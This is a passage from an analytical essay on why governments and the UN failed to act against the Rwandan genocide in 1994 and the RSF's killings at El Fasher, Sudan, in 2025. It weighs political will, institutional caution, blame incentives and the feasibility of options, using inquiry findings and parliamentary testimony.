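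This is a fair criticism of anyone who says the United States could easily have stopped the genocide. The estimate for policing is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes outsiders would have had to keep order across the whole country, whereas the RPF set up a government in July. Wertheim accepts that helping the RPF win might have been the most feasible strategy, but adds that some humanitarians might have objected to siding with a movement that had killed tens of thousands of civilians.

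His own history also makes it hard to attribute the inaction to these difficulties. Lower-ranking officials held some discussions of feasibility, but these went nowhere, and Clinton's senior advisers never seriously considered intervening. They could not have been put off by problems they had never examined. Anthony Lake said in 2003 that they should have explored intervention "a lot harder", although he still believed it would have failed. Wertheim explains the inaction by arguing that Americans did not yet believe their government had a duty to stop genocide by force. In the terms used here, that is closer to placing a low value on the outcome than to expecting a high cost.

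### The cheaper measures

Power also listed steps that needed no American combat troops, so her argument doesn't depend on a large intervention. When C is small, a measure can be worth taking even if it does little. Once the killing was under way, a measure that prevented 0.1% of 500,000 deaths would have saved 500 people.

The evidence is strongest on keeping the peacekeepers, because some of them stayed. About 450 troops held the airport and guarded a hotel, a stadium and the King Faisal Hospital in Kigali, where some 15,000 people took refuge, according to Dorn and colleagues. They credit UNAMIR with protecting about 20,000 people in all, a little below Power's figure. Extremists generally avoided large massacres in front of foreigners, though at some sites they took people away in small groups and killed them elsewhere.

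Even if 450 soldiers protected 20,000 people, it doesn't follow that 2,500 would have protected about 110,000. The guarded sites were in Kigali, which had only about 4 percent of Rwanda's population, and UNAMIR had no stocks of food, water, fuel or ammunition. Feil also reports that every government except Ghana's had told its contingent to protect itself at all costs, even if that meant standing by during killings. Keeping more peacekeepers would have saved more people only if their governments had changed those orders. Ingvar Carlsson, who chaired the UN inquiry, was suitably modest when he told the Security Council in 2000 that it could have prevented at least some of the tragedy (United Nations, 2000).

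Des Forges describes two occasions when foreign governments made outraged calls to the organisers of the Rwandan genocide, who then halted attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at the Hôtel des Mille Collines in Kigali. Two successes at one prominent hotel do not show that calls would have protected a rural church, and Kuperman thinks international condemnation mostly led the killers to hide what they were doing. But a call takes almost no effort, so even weak evidence justified making more of them.

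**Jamming the radio.** Des Forges argues that jamming would have stopped the organisers from giving orders directly to the population, because their only other channel, the military radio, did not broadcast to civilians. Kuperman replies that the organisers could still have directed the killing over the military network, and that threats from local authorities persuaded more people to take part than broadcasts did. Nobody tried jamming during the genocide, so neither argument has been tested directly. Power found that the Pentagon advised against jamming in early May, calling it ineffective and expensive at about $8,500 per flight hour. The Pentagon had reason to doubt that jamming would work, but its objection to the price is hard to take seriously.

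**Using the evacuation force.** About 1,000 French and Belgian soldiers flew in to rescue foreigners, and 250 US Marines waited across the border. Des Forges believes these troops and the peacekeepers could have deterred the killers by acting promptly. She cites Belgian military records of cases where soldiers deterred killers when they were allowed to use their weapons. Kuperman objects that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the lightly armed evacuation troops by five to one, and that the RPF had threatened to attack the troops if they stayed. This option was quick, but much riskier for the soldiers than the other options.

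Kuperman considers reinforcing UNAMIR before April 1994 the only proposal with a good chance of averting the genocide altogether. It would have taken about 3,500 additional well-equipped troops in Kigali, with authority to seize weapons without consulting the Rwandan police. Belgium asked for a stronger force in January and February 1994, but the United States and Britain blocked the idea before it came to a vote, citing the expense and the danger to peacekeepers. In his rejoinder to Des Forges, Kuperman himself attributes their opposition to a lack of will.

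The refusal alone is not enough to support that verdict, because the probability of genocide (p) was much lower in February than in April. If the chance of genocide was 5 percent and a force could prevent half of the deaths, it would save an expected 12,500 lives. That would easily justify reinforcing a peacekeeping mission, but only to an official who thought genocide was at least that likely. Evidence of what the officials expected would have to come from American and British papers from those two months.

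Dorn and colleagues suggest subtler steps for the same period. UN officials could have identified the plotters, exposed any foreign aid funding militia training, and pressed President Habyarimana to dismiss the people responsible. These steps would have required few resources, but it is hard to say how much they would have added. The Foreign Service Journal article argues that outsiders had already tried every peacemaking tool in Rwanda, including diplomacy with material inducements, multilateral negotiations and a peacekeeping force.

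### Tests for a missed opportunity

With so many options to choose from, it is easy to find one that looks as if it would have worked. Three questions help to test a claim that leaders missed an opportunity:

1. **Did anyone know of the option at the time?** Hindsight suggests actions that no official had reason to consider.
2. **How long is the causal chain from the action to the better outcome?** If a plan needs five things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole plan has about a 33 percent chance. With two such steps the chance is 64 percent.
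3. **Was there a turning point?** The claim is stronger if it identifies a moment when a different decision could plausibly have changed the course of events.

The main proposals for Rwanda do unequally well:

| Proposal | Known at the time | Causal chain | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce UNAMIR in January or February | Yes, Belgium asked for it | Long: troops arrive, find weapons and deter the plotters | Unclear, with the plane crash still weeks away |
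| Send 5,000 troops nationwide in April | Partly, since Dallaire's first request was for Kigali | Long: airlift, control of Kigali, then the countryside | Yes, but it passed within days |
| Jam the radio | Yes, the Pentagon considered it | Medium: fewer people hear the orders and fewer obey | None clear |
| Keep the remaining peacekeepers | Yes, Washington told its ambassador to oppose it | Short: guards stay with people already at the sites | Yes, the decisions of 15 to 21 April |

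The tests favour small actions because short causal chains usually lead to limited results. Reinforcing UNAMIR early might have saved far more people than keeping the remaining troops in April, but its effect is less certain. Comparing several crises can help assess longer chains. In *Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized*, Jentleson (1999) used a case-study method based on Alexander George's work to examine why preventive diplomacy succeeded or failed in ten conflicts and near-conflicts after the Cold War. Including successes is important because a measure that appears in every failure may also appear in every success.

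Keeping the peacekeepers passes all three tests, so the decision to cut the force is the best candidate for a missed opportunity once the genocide had begun. But this doesn't show what American officials wanted. If Richard Clarke sincerely believed, as he told Power, that the remaining troops could help nobody, he had set e to zero, which makes p × e × L zero however much he cared about the victims. His belief was easy to check, though, because thousands of people were sheltering under UN guard in Kigali and Dallaire was still there to ask. A record of whether American officials asked him, and what they did with his answer, would be better evidence of political will than anything Clarke said afterwards.

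## Checking how institutions treat risk

Even when a warning is clear and a workable option exists, the decision to act usually passes through officials who will have to answer for it if it goes wrong. Their caution can stop an organisation from acting although most of the people in it want to prevent the atrocity. To find out whether this happened in a given case, an investigator can start by asking what an official stood to lose by acting and by not acting.

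### The blame threshold

Suppose an official has to decide whether to back a warning, and cares only about avoiding blame. Backing it brings blame F if the alarm turns out to be false. Ignoring it brings blame M if the atrocity happens. If p is the chance of the atrocity, the official can expect (1 − p) × F from backing the warning and p × M from ignoring it, and so will back it only if

p > F / (F + M)

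If officials are blamed four times as much for a false alarm as for a miss, they minimize blame by acting only when the probability of atrocities is above 80 percent. Early warnings seldom reach that level. Even among the cases Harff used to build her model, only about half of the crises it flagged led to mass killing.

The president in the earlier example would accept the burdens of an intervention to save an expected 15,000 lives. If the massacre is coming, intervening saves 125,000 people, so this president wants to act at any probability above 15,000/125,000, or 12 percent. A 20 percent chance is therefore high enough for the president to act, but much too low for a self-protecting official to pass the warning on. Their thresholds would match only if a missed massacre brought the official about seven times as much blame as a false alarm.

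This gets worse when a warning must pass through several cautious officials. If four officials in a row each independently pass on 70 percent of the warnings that deserve it, only about 24 percent of those warnings reach the top, even if none of the officials is callous or unusually timid.

Another problem arises if successful prevention looks like a false alarm. If it always did, an official for whom F was larger than M would never act, however likely the atrocity, because acting would bring blame of at least M whatever happened, while doing nothing would bring at most M. But prevention usually leaves some evidence of the threat, such as the weapons seized in a raid on an arms cache.

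"Institutions avoid risk" can be as circular as "leaders lacked the will" if the only evidence for F and M is that nobody acted. Better evidence comes from what happened to people after earlier alarms and misses. Power gave some for both F and M in a talk at the Carnegie Council. Six months before the genocide in Rwanda, killers in Burundi had murdered about 50,000 people. The United States did nothing and nobody complained, so M must have looked close to zero. Power also said that most people who noticed the extermination of the Tutsi and cared about it avoided the word "genocide" at first, because they feared they wouldn't be invited to the next meeting if they exaggerated. Losing an invitation is trivial compared with a massacre, but the explanation only requires F to be large compared with M.

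### Why headquarters refused the raid

Headquarters in New York replied to Dallaire's January cable the same evening, in a message sent under Kofi Annan's name and signed by his deputy, Iqbal Riza. Headquarters pointed to inconsistencies in the information, asked Booh Booh for his assessment and forbade even reconnaissance for the time being. According to the United Nations inquiry, Booh Booh answered that Twagiramungu had total confidence in the informant, and that Dallaire would rehearse the operation, carry it out with overwhelming force and call it off at any sign of undue risk. Headquarters refused, singling out the paragraph that described this plan. It wrote that the operation clearly exceeded the mandate, and that the overriding consideration was to avoid "a course of action that might lead to the use of force".

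Annan later explained the decision in his memoir, which Anjali Dayal quotes in War on the Rocks. He wrote that his department's greatest fear was another military disaster with heavy casualties, and that they saw in Dallaire's request "the ingredients of a disaster" like the failed raid in Mogadishu three months earlier. His account deserves more trust than most memoirs, which are usually weak evidence of motive because the writer knows how things turned out. It matches what headquarters wrote at the time and does not flatter him.

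The mandate was also a real obstacle, because the Security Council had deliberately excluded helping to recover weapons. But headquarters was not looking for ways around it. In November 1993 Dallaire had sent New York draft rules of engagement that would have let his troops use force against ethnically or politically motivated crimes such as executions, but he never got a formal answer.

Headquarters chose the safer course for the peacekeepers when it sent Dallaire and Booh Booh to confront President Habyarimana and his party, but this may have put the Tutsi in more danger. After the meetings, Booh Booh reported that the party's president seemed unnerved and was said to have ordered his people to hand out weapons faster.

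Annan's reason fits the blame formula imperfectly. In the formula, F arises only from a false alarm, so better information makes acting safer. But a raid can get peacekeepers killed even if the informant is right about the weapons. The mission's confirmation a few days later that the weapons existed did not reduce the danger Annan had in mind. More precise warnings will not help much where an institution fears the dangers of responding more than being wrong.

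Staff overload may also have contributed. In 1994 the peacekeeping department had about 200 people to oversee 70,000 in the field, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing*. A raid would have needed much more of their attention than a refusal did.

### Protecting the organisation

Michael Barnett worked on Somalia at the US Mission to the UN before his superiors assigned him to cover Rwanda in January 1994, when he knew very little about the country. In *Eyewitness to a Genocide*, Barnett (2002) argues that the UN's indifference came from reasoned choices that the people making them could defend on moral grounds, rather than from incompetence or cynicism.

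Barnett described how this worked when he answered a question after Power's talk at the Carnegie Council. In the early 1990s the UN took on so many missions with so few resources that it was bound to fail at some of them. Officials therefore set priorities by writing rules about when peacekeeping was appropriate, including a rule that there had to be a peace to keep. This seemingly sensible rule excluded countries still at war. One of Barnett's bosses at the US Mission summed up the result as "If you really need us, we won't be there."

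On this account, F includes harm to peacekeeping itself and to everyone whom later missions might protect, as well as the blame that falls on one person. An official who believes that another failure like Somalia would end peacekeeping has an unselfish reason to demand near certainty before taking a risk. But this reasoning is incomplete, because a massacre in front of peacekeepers can also discredit peacekeeping. Rwanda arguably did the UN at least as much harm as Somalia had.

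Barnett's account is persuasive partly because he shared these beliefs in 1994 and now criticises himself for it. Still, people who did nothing during a genocide have a strong motive to remember their inaction as principled. The January cable is better evidence that the concern was genuine, because headquarters wrote it before anyone had to account for a genocide.

### A policy nobody would abandon

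In War on the Rocks, Dayal questions whether "inaction" is the right word for the period before April 1994. She cites Bruce Jones, who wrote one of the few detailed studies of the Arusha negotiations and called Rwanda "a story about the failure of actions taken". Regional governments began mediating within days of the invasion in 1990. The resulting agreement was detailed enough to cover the transfer of social security contributions for returning refugees, which suggests that many of those involved expected to carry it out.

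The agreement promised pensions and retraining to soldiers who would lose their jobs when the armies merged, but neither side had the money. Even rumours of demobilisation had been setting off mutinies since 1992. The American embassy cabled that implementing the accord would be enormously expensive. The World Bank and the UN's development agency then tried to raise the money and failed.

Dayal argues that decision-makers thought they had already solved the problem in Rwanda. Madeleine Albright wrote in 1993 that both parties seemed willing to lay down their arms, unlike those in Angola or Bosnia. So governments and the UN chose tools for managing a transition from war to peace and kept using them even as the evidence changed.

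The United Nations inquiry reports that on 14 January, three days after headquarters had refused to allow the raid, Boutros-Ghali told Habyarimana that the UN would have to leave unless the parties made progress on the transitional government. He was still making the threat on 1 March, when he told a Rwandan envoy that the UN could be gone within fifteen days. The threat could only influence people who wanted the UN to stay. Dallaire's informant had described a plot to drive the Belgian peacekeepers out, so the extremists had little to fear from a withdrawal.

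On 15 April, more than a week into the genocide, the president of the Security Council issued a press statement that called a ceasefire the immediate priority and the Arusha agreement the only viable framework, but did not mention the massacres. Three days later, the peacekeeping department decided it should tell the Council to consider a total withdrawal because no ceasefire was in sight. By the next day, it had added reinforcement to the options. But a ceasefire was the wrong remedy. As Power pointed out, the Hutu government wanted one because it would have held off the RPF, the only army likely to stop the killing.

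Dayal distinguishes failures of will from failures of policy selection. In the first, leaders will not spend enough to protect the victims. In the second, they spend time and money on a plan that does not fit the problem, and are slow to see that it has failed. After Rwanda, governments accepted the responsibility to protect and gave most peacekeepers authority to use force. Both measures are remedies for a lack of will. But if campaigners had raised more concern about Rwanda in 1993, they might simply have won more support for the Arusha peace process. For a badly chosen policy, Dayal recommends recognising sooner that a peace process has failed, and securing the money while the parties are still negotiating.

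The agreement may also have been bad from the start. A diplomat who served at the American embassy in Kigali writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that its sponsors underestimated how determined both sides were to win. The agreement stripped Habyarimana's regime of political power and split the security forces equally with the RPF, which he thinks set the conditions for reprisal and genocide. His view reflects some hindsight, since the same terms would look statesmanlike if the transition had worked.

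Arusha explains much less of the failure to act after 6 April. Dayal concludes that powerful governments then chose to do nothing, and that this doomed Rwandans. Even before April, the limits on funding suggest that policy choice was not the only problem. The Security Council wanted the agreement to succeed but created a much smaller force than the parties had asked for. Wanting an outcome without being prepared to pay for it is a lack of will in the narrow sense. Dayal's evidence shows that outsiders misdirected their effort and that they were willing to make only a fairly limited one.

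In other cases, an analyst can find out when a policy's sponsors first had good evidence that it was failing, and then check what they did. If they put more money and senior people into the same plan, they probably chose badly. If they withdrew both and tried nothing else, lack of will is the better explanation.

### Biases in officials' judgement

People may hold on to a failing policy, or put off prevention, because of ordinary errors in thinking about risk. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher 2008) reviews the psychology of these errors and its implications for analysts and policymakers. It deliberately excludes errors that come from motives, such as wishful thinking, so the biases it covers should affect officials equally whether or not they care about the victims.

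| Bias | What researchers found | What Woocher infers for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to certain losses | People will risk a larger loss to avoid a smaller, certain one | Leaders resist paying for prevention now, and are slow to give up a project they have already paid for |
| Extension neglect | People offered the same sum to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000 | Leaders' efforts do not grow with the number of victims |
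| Psychic numbing | People gave less after reading one victim's story with statistics than after the story alone | Leaders fail to grasp very large death tolls |
| Anchoring | Estimates stay too close to a starting number, even an irrelevant one | Past massacres of a few thousand may have held down forecasts for Rwanda |
| Availability | Events seem likelier when people can easily picture them | Analysts overrate scenarios they have written out, and nobody takes an unimaginable one seriously |

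The middle column rests on experiments and other studies of judgement, mostly with people who were not making decisions about massacres. The right-hand column is inference. The closest thing to direct evidence is research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Woocher cites as showing that political experts in many fields make such errors. After scenario exercises, some experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. Woocher expects professional analysts to do better than most people, and leaders, who have less time, to do worse. He thinks analysts will tend to overestimate risks while policymakers gamble that nothing will happen. He calls this far from definitive, partly because some of the biases can work in either direction.

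In Rwanda, a reluctance to cut losses fits the attachment to the Arusha Accords very well. It fits poorly with Belgium's withdrawal after ten of its soldiers were killed, and with the Security Council's subsequent vote to withdraw most of the UN force. The same bias could also account for these withdrawals if governments saw further casualties as the certain loss. But if it can account for both staying and leaving, it explains neither unless the records show which loss officials had in mind beforehand.

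Woocher's remedies have a similar weakness. Knowing about a bias is not enough to correct it, so he suggests presenting prevention as an investment, or stressing how much a government has already put into a country. Stressing past efforts might well keep a leader involved, but it might also strengthen the kind of attachment that kept diplomats working on Arusha after it had stopped making sense.

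### Will at one remove

An article from the NYU Center on International Cooperation calls institutional caution "action aversion" and traces it to misaligned incentives and a low tolerance for risk. It says that weak evidence is not the problem. However, it also lists limited political will among the reasons warnings fail, alongside institutional inertia and fragmented accountability, without specifying how much each contributes. Its remedies include clear thresholds for action and shared protocols between agencies. These would lower F in the blame formula, because an official who has followed an agreed rule has a defence if the alarm turns out to be false.

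Governments could adopt such rules if they wanted to, which gives defenders of the political-will explanation a good reply. Governments write the UN's mandates and set its budget, and leaders decide whom to promote at home. If they punish false alarms and forgive misses, cautious officials are giving them what they want, and institutional caution results from their own lack of will. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review of books by Barnett, Jones and L. R. Melvern, finds that the UN was responsible for failing to stop the genocide, but also that the books are a devastating indictment of the most powerful states' leaders and citizens.

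The most useful evidence is whether leaders set routine aside when they cared about the result. In January and February 1994, UN headquarters had held Dallaire strictly to his mandate. On 9 April, according to the United Nations inquiry, it told him he could use his discretion to exceed the mandate if this was essential for evacuating foreigners. Two days later, French troops evacuated the foreigners from a technical school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken refuge. The Belgian peacekeepers guarding the school then left, and the soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of those who remained.

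Evacuating foreigners was less dangerous than protecting the Tutsi. Headquarters still ruled out combat except in self-defence, and an evacuation is over in days, whereas protecting the Tutsi meant confronting the killers for as long as the attacks continued. But the cable of 9 April shows that headquarters could loosen the mandate quickly when member states' own citizens were at risk.

Washington's record is similar. Once President Clinton wanted results, his staff found ways to act, on the Rwandan refugees in July 1994 and on Bosnia in 1995. But in late May 1994, senior American officials at a meeting on Rwanda ended up discussing what colour to paint the armoured vehicles they were lending the UN. George Moose, the assistant secretary of state for African affairs, called it bureaucracy at its worst. One observer concluded that the meeting was not meant to produce anything important, according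 to The Foreign Service Journal, which would mean the bureaucracy was doing what its political leaders wanted.

This argument has limits. Leaders can override a routine only if they know what it is blocking, and the Security Council never saw Dallaire's cable. No single leader controls the UN's incentives, either. Belgium wanted a stronger mission in early 1994 but couldn't get one alone.

Reform also takes leaders' time, which they may withhold for reasons other than indifference. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once offered to help the CIA improve its analysis if one of its ten most senior people would spend a whole day at a workshop, and he never heard back. Woocher thinks busy schedules may partly explain the lack of response.

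| Evidence | Suggests institutional caution | Suggests will at one remove |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders knew | Officials filtered out the warning | Leaders knew that a routine was blocking action and left it alone |
| Exceptions | Officials were just as cautious where leaders cared | Leaders set the routine aside where they cared |
| Power to change the rules | Many governments had to agree | One leader could have given the order |
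| After a known failure | Leaders changed the incentives, and old habits persisted | Leaders changed the wording and kept the incentives |

Peacekeeping since Rwanda bears on the last row. Most peacekeepers now have authority to use force to protect civilians, but they rarely do, and they find it especially hard against government troops, as Dayal notes in War on the Rocks. Perhaps the caution formed under earlier mandates has persisted. Or perhaps the governments that supply the troops still tell them to avoid casualties, as nearly all did in 1994, in which case the caution comes from those governments. The orders those governments give their contingents would show which explanation is right.

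The refusal of the January raid looks more like institutional caution, because headquarters decided within about a day without consulting the Council. But the mission had briefed the Belgian, French and American ambassadors, who said they would consult their capitals. If those governments learned that headquarters had forbidden the raid and were content with that, the caution was partly theirs. Their replies to the ambassadors in January 1994 would be the best evidence of whether this happened.

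## Applying the checks to El Fasher, Sudan, in 2025

Most of the government and UN cables and memos about El Fasher, a city in the Darfur region of western Sudan, are still secret. Governments and the UN took years to release the similar papers that show how they handled Rwanda. The best evidence so far on El Fasher comes from UN investigators, Britain's aid watchdog and witnesses who testified to British MPs. It covers Britain much better than the United States. Britain is the Security Council's "penholder" on Sudan, which means it leads in drafting the Council's resolutions on the country.

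### The siege and the killings

War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that had been the army's ally. The RSF later besieged El Fasher, the army's last base in Darfur. In Resolution 2736 of 13 June 2024, the Security Council called for an end to the siege, according to a question to ministers in Parallel Parliament's *Sudan* (2025). The siege continued, and in April 2025 the RSF overran Zamzam, a nearby camp that by one estimate held at least 500,000 displaced people. The RSF captured El Fasher on about 26 and 27 October 2025, after 18 months of siege, and committed mass killings in and around the city, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026).

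The number of dead is very uncertain. Sarah Champion, who chairs the House of Commons International Development Committee, told MPs on 18 November that an academic had given a "low estimate" of 60,000 killed in three weeks (Champion 2025, *2025 Speech on Gaza and Sudan*). Another member of the committee, Monica Harding, later said that people at the Chad border had expected 90,000 arrivals after the city fell, but only 45,000 came. Some of the missing are probably dead, but others may be captives or have fled elsewhere, so the shortfall can't confirm the estimate.

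The legal findings are firmer. In February 2026 the UN mission reported the hallmarks of at least three of the acts that can constitute genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026). In July it concluded that the RSF had committed genocide through mass killings, gang rapes and deliberate starvation that formed part of an intentional policy, according to ICTJ's *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan's RSF* (2026). These are investigators' conclusions, and no court has yet convicted anyone based on them.

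### Whether anyone could have acted on the warnings

Human Rights Watch called the atrocities "wholly predictable", because the RSF had behaved the same way elsewhere in Darfur. But it wrote this four months after the city fell, when hindsight bias was hard to avoid, so messages from before the fall are better evidence.

The most specific warnings came from the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, which uses satellite images and other data to detect threats to civilians. In the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026), the lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, described his dealings with Britain's Foreign Office. Shayna Lewis of PAEMA, a group that works to prevent mass atrocities, had testified to the same committee just after El Fasher fell, in *The situation in Sudan* (2025).

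| Date | Sender and recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2024 | Yale lab to the Foreign Office in London | Phone data linking RSF commanders' bases to Abu Dhabi |
| Late January 2025 | Yale lab to the foreign secretary's staff, then in Chad | Zamzam is under urgent threat |
| Up to October 2025 | PAEMA to several governments and the UN | Twenty briefings on the risk of mass atrocities |
| 26 September 2025 | Yale lab to Britain's mission to the UN | El Fasher is about to fall, and Britain should plan for genocidal killing |

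The last of these warnings was easily good enough to act on. It named the city and the attackers, and it said vehicles for breaching the final minefield were already in position. The assault came a month later. British officials had been dealing with the lab for at least 16 months and had turned to it for evidence, so they can hardly have thought it unreliable. Raymond's team drafted a cable for the British officer to send to London. Raymond believes the officer sent it, but he doesn't know for certain.

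Raymond is an interested witness, because his warnings look better if the government's response looks bad. But British officials have confirmed the main point. Kate Foster, the Foreign Office's Africa director, told MPs on 28 October that El Fasher was a risk "that has been coming over an extended period of time". The government also says it brought forward £10 million for a humanitarian fund in early October as conditions in North Darfur got worse, according to ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026). This shows that somebody was reading the reports and could move money quickly, but it doesn't prove that officials expected a massacre, since they would have wanted the money for a hungry city anyway.

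Unlike General Dallaire's cable, PAEMA's warnings reached the Security Council. Lewis briefed it herself twice in the nine months before the city fell.

The earlier warnings were less useful. The phone data of May 2024 suggested who was supporting the RSF, but not when an assault would come. Officials might also have begun to discount repeated alarms as the city held out for over a year. By late September 2025 that excuse was weak. A month was enough time for phone calls, public accusations and sanctions, though probably not for assembling a protection force.

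### What Britain could have done

In October 2024 Foreign Office officials wrote a paper on protecting civilians in Sudan. It is unpublished, but the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the aid watchdog, described it a year later in ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*. The paper set out four options:

1. Establish an international protection mechanism.
2. Support protection work that local people lead.
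3. Support accountability, and engage with the armed groups.
4. Pay for more protection through humanitarian aid.

Britain chose the fourth option, which ICAI calls the least ambitious. It gave an extra £10 million to the International Committee of the Red Cross for protection and other work, and supported two smaller organisations. Officials told ICAI that they saw the value of local protection work, but that the country team was too stretched to take on a complicated new programme.

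It isn't clear who made this choice. Liz Ditchburn, an ICAI commissioner, told MPs that officials had put the options to ministers for a decision. Baroness Chapman, the minister for Africa, said in June 2026 that she did not think ministers had ever turned down the most ambitious option on Sudan. But she had taken on the Africa role only in September 2025, almost a year after the paper.

The first option was difficult because an international force would normally need the Security Council's approval. In November 2024, Russia vetoed a draft resolution by Britain and Sierra Leone on protecting civilians, which the other 14 members supported. The veto came after the options paper, so it can't have caused the choice, though officials may well have expected it. Ditchburn said that doubts about political feasibility were one reason for choosing a less ambitious option. Foster said her team had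 developed several options at different times and could not get them through the Council. On this measure, the explanation that governments lacked a workable plan is convincing.

Governments could put pressure on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without the Council. Lewis said that a UN report had linked the UAE to the RSF's weapons by January 2024. Raymond thinks Britain should have warned publicly that genocidal killing was imminent, named the UAE as the RSF's main backer, built a coalition and enforced Resolution 2736. He also told MPs that Britain could have imposed sanctions on Emirati officials, according to Novara Media's *David Lammy ‘Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan’*.

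Raymond's best evidence that pressure would have worked comes from June 2024. When the Council passed Resolution 2736, he says, a confidential source told his team that the UAE had ordered the RSF to pause its assault, and satellites showed RSF vehicles stopping. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, had their best chance to escape during the pause. The attack resumed once the RSF and the UAE concluded that nobody would enforce the resolution.

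If this account is right, a single diplomatic step, without military force, gave a great many people time to leave. Satellite images can confirm that the vehicles stopped, but only the secret source explains why. The RSF might instead have paused to resupply or to see what the Council would do next. So the episode is good evidence that the RSF could be stopped for a time, but weaker evidence that Britain could have stopped it again by confronting the UAE.

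Chapman argues that confrontation could have made things worse. She told MPs that about 12 countries were interfering in Sudan. A government willing to sell drones to the RSF could easily cut ties with Britain, she said, leaving Britain with no influence to bring the parties together. If she is right, a public accusation would fail the decision rule even if it were easy to make.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official in late September 2025 saw a 50 percent chance of a massacre that would kill 20,000 people. If publicly naming the UAE would prevent 5 percent of the deaths, it would save an expected 0.5 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 500 lives. If it would instead end private talks that were preventing 5 percent of the deaths, and achieve nothing else, 500 more people would be expected to die. Britain kept its access to the UAE, and El Fasher fell anyway. This suggests that the access was of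 little use, but it doesn't prove that a public accusation would have achieved more.

### Where the proposals stopped

Raymond says the Foreign Office told his team in 2024 to warn only once that the city was falling, and only when they were sure. Kate Ferguson of Protection Approaches, a British charity that works to prevent identity-based violence, described the same attitude as "don't cry wolf". She also told MPs that officials faced no consequences for hesitating.

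The blame threshold predicts this. If officials expect 20 times as much blame for a false alarm as for a miss, they will back a warning only when the chance of disaster is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. A rule that allows warnings only once a city is certain to fall is of little use for prevention, because by then most of the measures that might have helped are no longer possible.

Staffing also mattered. Britain had evacuated its embassy from Khartoum in April 2023 and dismissed most of its Sudanese staff, and the office that replaced it worked from Ethiopia and Kenya. Foster told MPs she had enough people to develop protection options, while the watchdog found that the country team was overstretched. Both can be true, because writing a proposal takes far fewer people than running a programme in a war.

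Money is a less likely obstacle. Britain's aid to Sudan fell from £142.6 million in 2020–21 to £31.1 million in 2022–23, but recovered to £145.8 million in 2024–25, when El Fasher was under siege. The earlier cuts had weakened programmes and partners' trust, according to ICAI, so they probably did some lasting damage. American cuts had a more direct effect. The US Agency for International Development was the largest donor to the Emergency Response Rooms, the volunteer groups that deliver much of Sudan's local relief, until President Trump's administration dismantled the agency in 2025. Lewis said nobody had replaced the money. UN staff also told her that aid cuts had kept them from restoring phone and internet access for civilians, who had been in a communications blackout since February 2024.

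Ferguson blamed the choice of the least ambitious option on the lack of any strategy for preventing atrocities, and on a reluctance within the Foreign Office's Sudan team to accept the idea of atrocity prevention, rather than on resources. The 2024 general election was another obstacle. Andrew Mitchell, a minister who wanted to do more, had asked her and a colleague for a list of people to phone, and the election was announced just as they sent it. Election rules then prevented him from completing several steps he had already started.

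Some of the caution came from ministers. Raymond thinks the atrocity prevention team did what it could within limits they had set. The staff shortage was also easy to fix. After the city fell, the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, ordered an increase, and the government added more than 15 people. ICAI reported in July 2026 that Britain had since taken up more of the options in the 2024 paper, including more local protection work. If ministers learned from the paper in 2024 that a lack of staff ruled out a better option, they could have ordered the increase a year earlier, and the obstacle was partly their own lack of will.

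### What ministers were willing to give up

Two days after the RSF entered the city, Lewis told MPs that they were seeing a lack of political will. Part of her evidence was that governments had not taken up experts' proposals. If that were the only evidence, the explanation would be circular. A version that the records could refute is that, between June 2024 and October 2025, British foreign secretaries would not put their relationship with the UAE at serious risk to protect El Fasher, even by taking steps they thought likely to work.

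There is good evidence that ministers cared to some extent. David Lammy, the foreign secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, wrote in a December 2024 letter that the government was focused "above all" on protecting civilians, advancing talks and getting aid in (Lammy 2024). Writing a letter requires no sacrifice, but Britain also made Sudan one of its three humanitarian priorities, alongside Ukraine and Gaza (Devex, *Are UK aid commitments to equality and localization failing in Sudan?*), and spent £231.3 million on Sudan and its neighbours in 2024–25. Lammy visited refugees in Chad in January 2025 and co-hosted an international conference on Sudan in April.

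The evidence about the UAE points the other way, and Raymond is not the only source for it. Foreign Office staff told ICAI that their approach to Gulf countries had to accommodate commercial relationships, security cooperation and other British interests. ICAI concluded that these interests, along with wider geopolitics, had constrained Britain's stance. It published the review on 15 October 2025, before the city fell, so hindsight about the massacre cannot have shaped its conclusion.

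Raymond says that when he showed officials the phone data in May 2024, they asked him to publish it. They told him the government was facing pressure and threats from the UAE, and that evidence from an outside source would give it political cover. He says nothing changed when Labour replaced the Conservatives that July, and that officials called the pressure significant without saying what it involved.

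Lewis also pointed to an open export licence that Britain granted in September 2024 for military equipment going to the UAE, months after the UN report on arms for the RSF. A *Guardian* article later reported that British equipment had been found on battlefields in Sudan. Chapman replied that the items, including vehicle engines, had been sold some time before and diverted, and that she did not believe the article described their use accurately. Even if she is right, Britain could have refused the licence without facing a Russian veto or needing extra staff in Nairobi. Refusing it might not have saved anyone in El Fasher, since the RSF's most important weapons came from elsewhere, but granting it suggests that ministers gave priority to Britain's relationship with the UAE.

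Chapman rejects the charge that Britain put trade with the UAE ahead of preventing genocide, and says she has discussed the matter "at the highest level within the Government". Clinton's senior advisers never discussed Rwanda in this way. If British ministers did weigh a confrontation with the UAE and decide against it, they chose to stay silent. The minutes might show whether they did so because they expected a confrontation to fail or because they were unwilling to accept the consequences of one that might succeed.

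Whatever their reasons, ministers faced little pressure to change course. David Mundell, a Conservative MP, complained that the government had made no statement to the Commons solely about Sudan since the April conference, though it made regular statements about Gaza and Ukraine. Raymond said that students, celebrities and religious leaders had campaigned for peacekeepers in Darfur 20 years earlier, but that no such demand existed now.

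### Two comparisons

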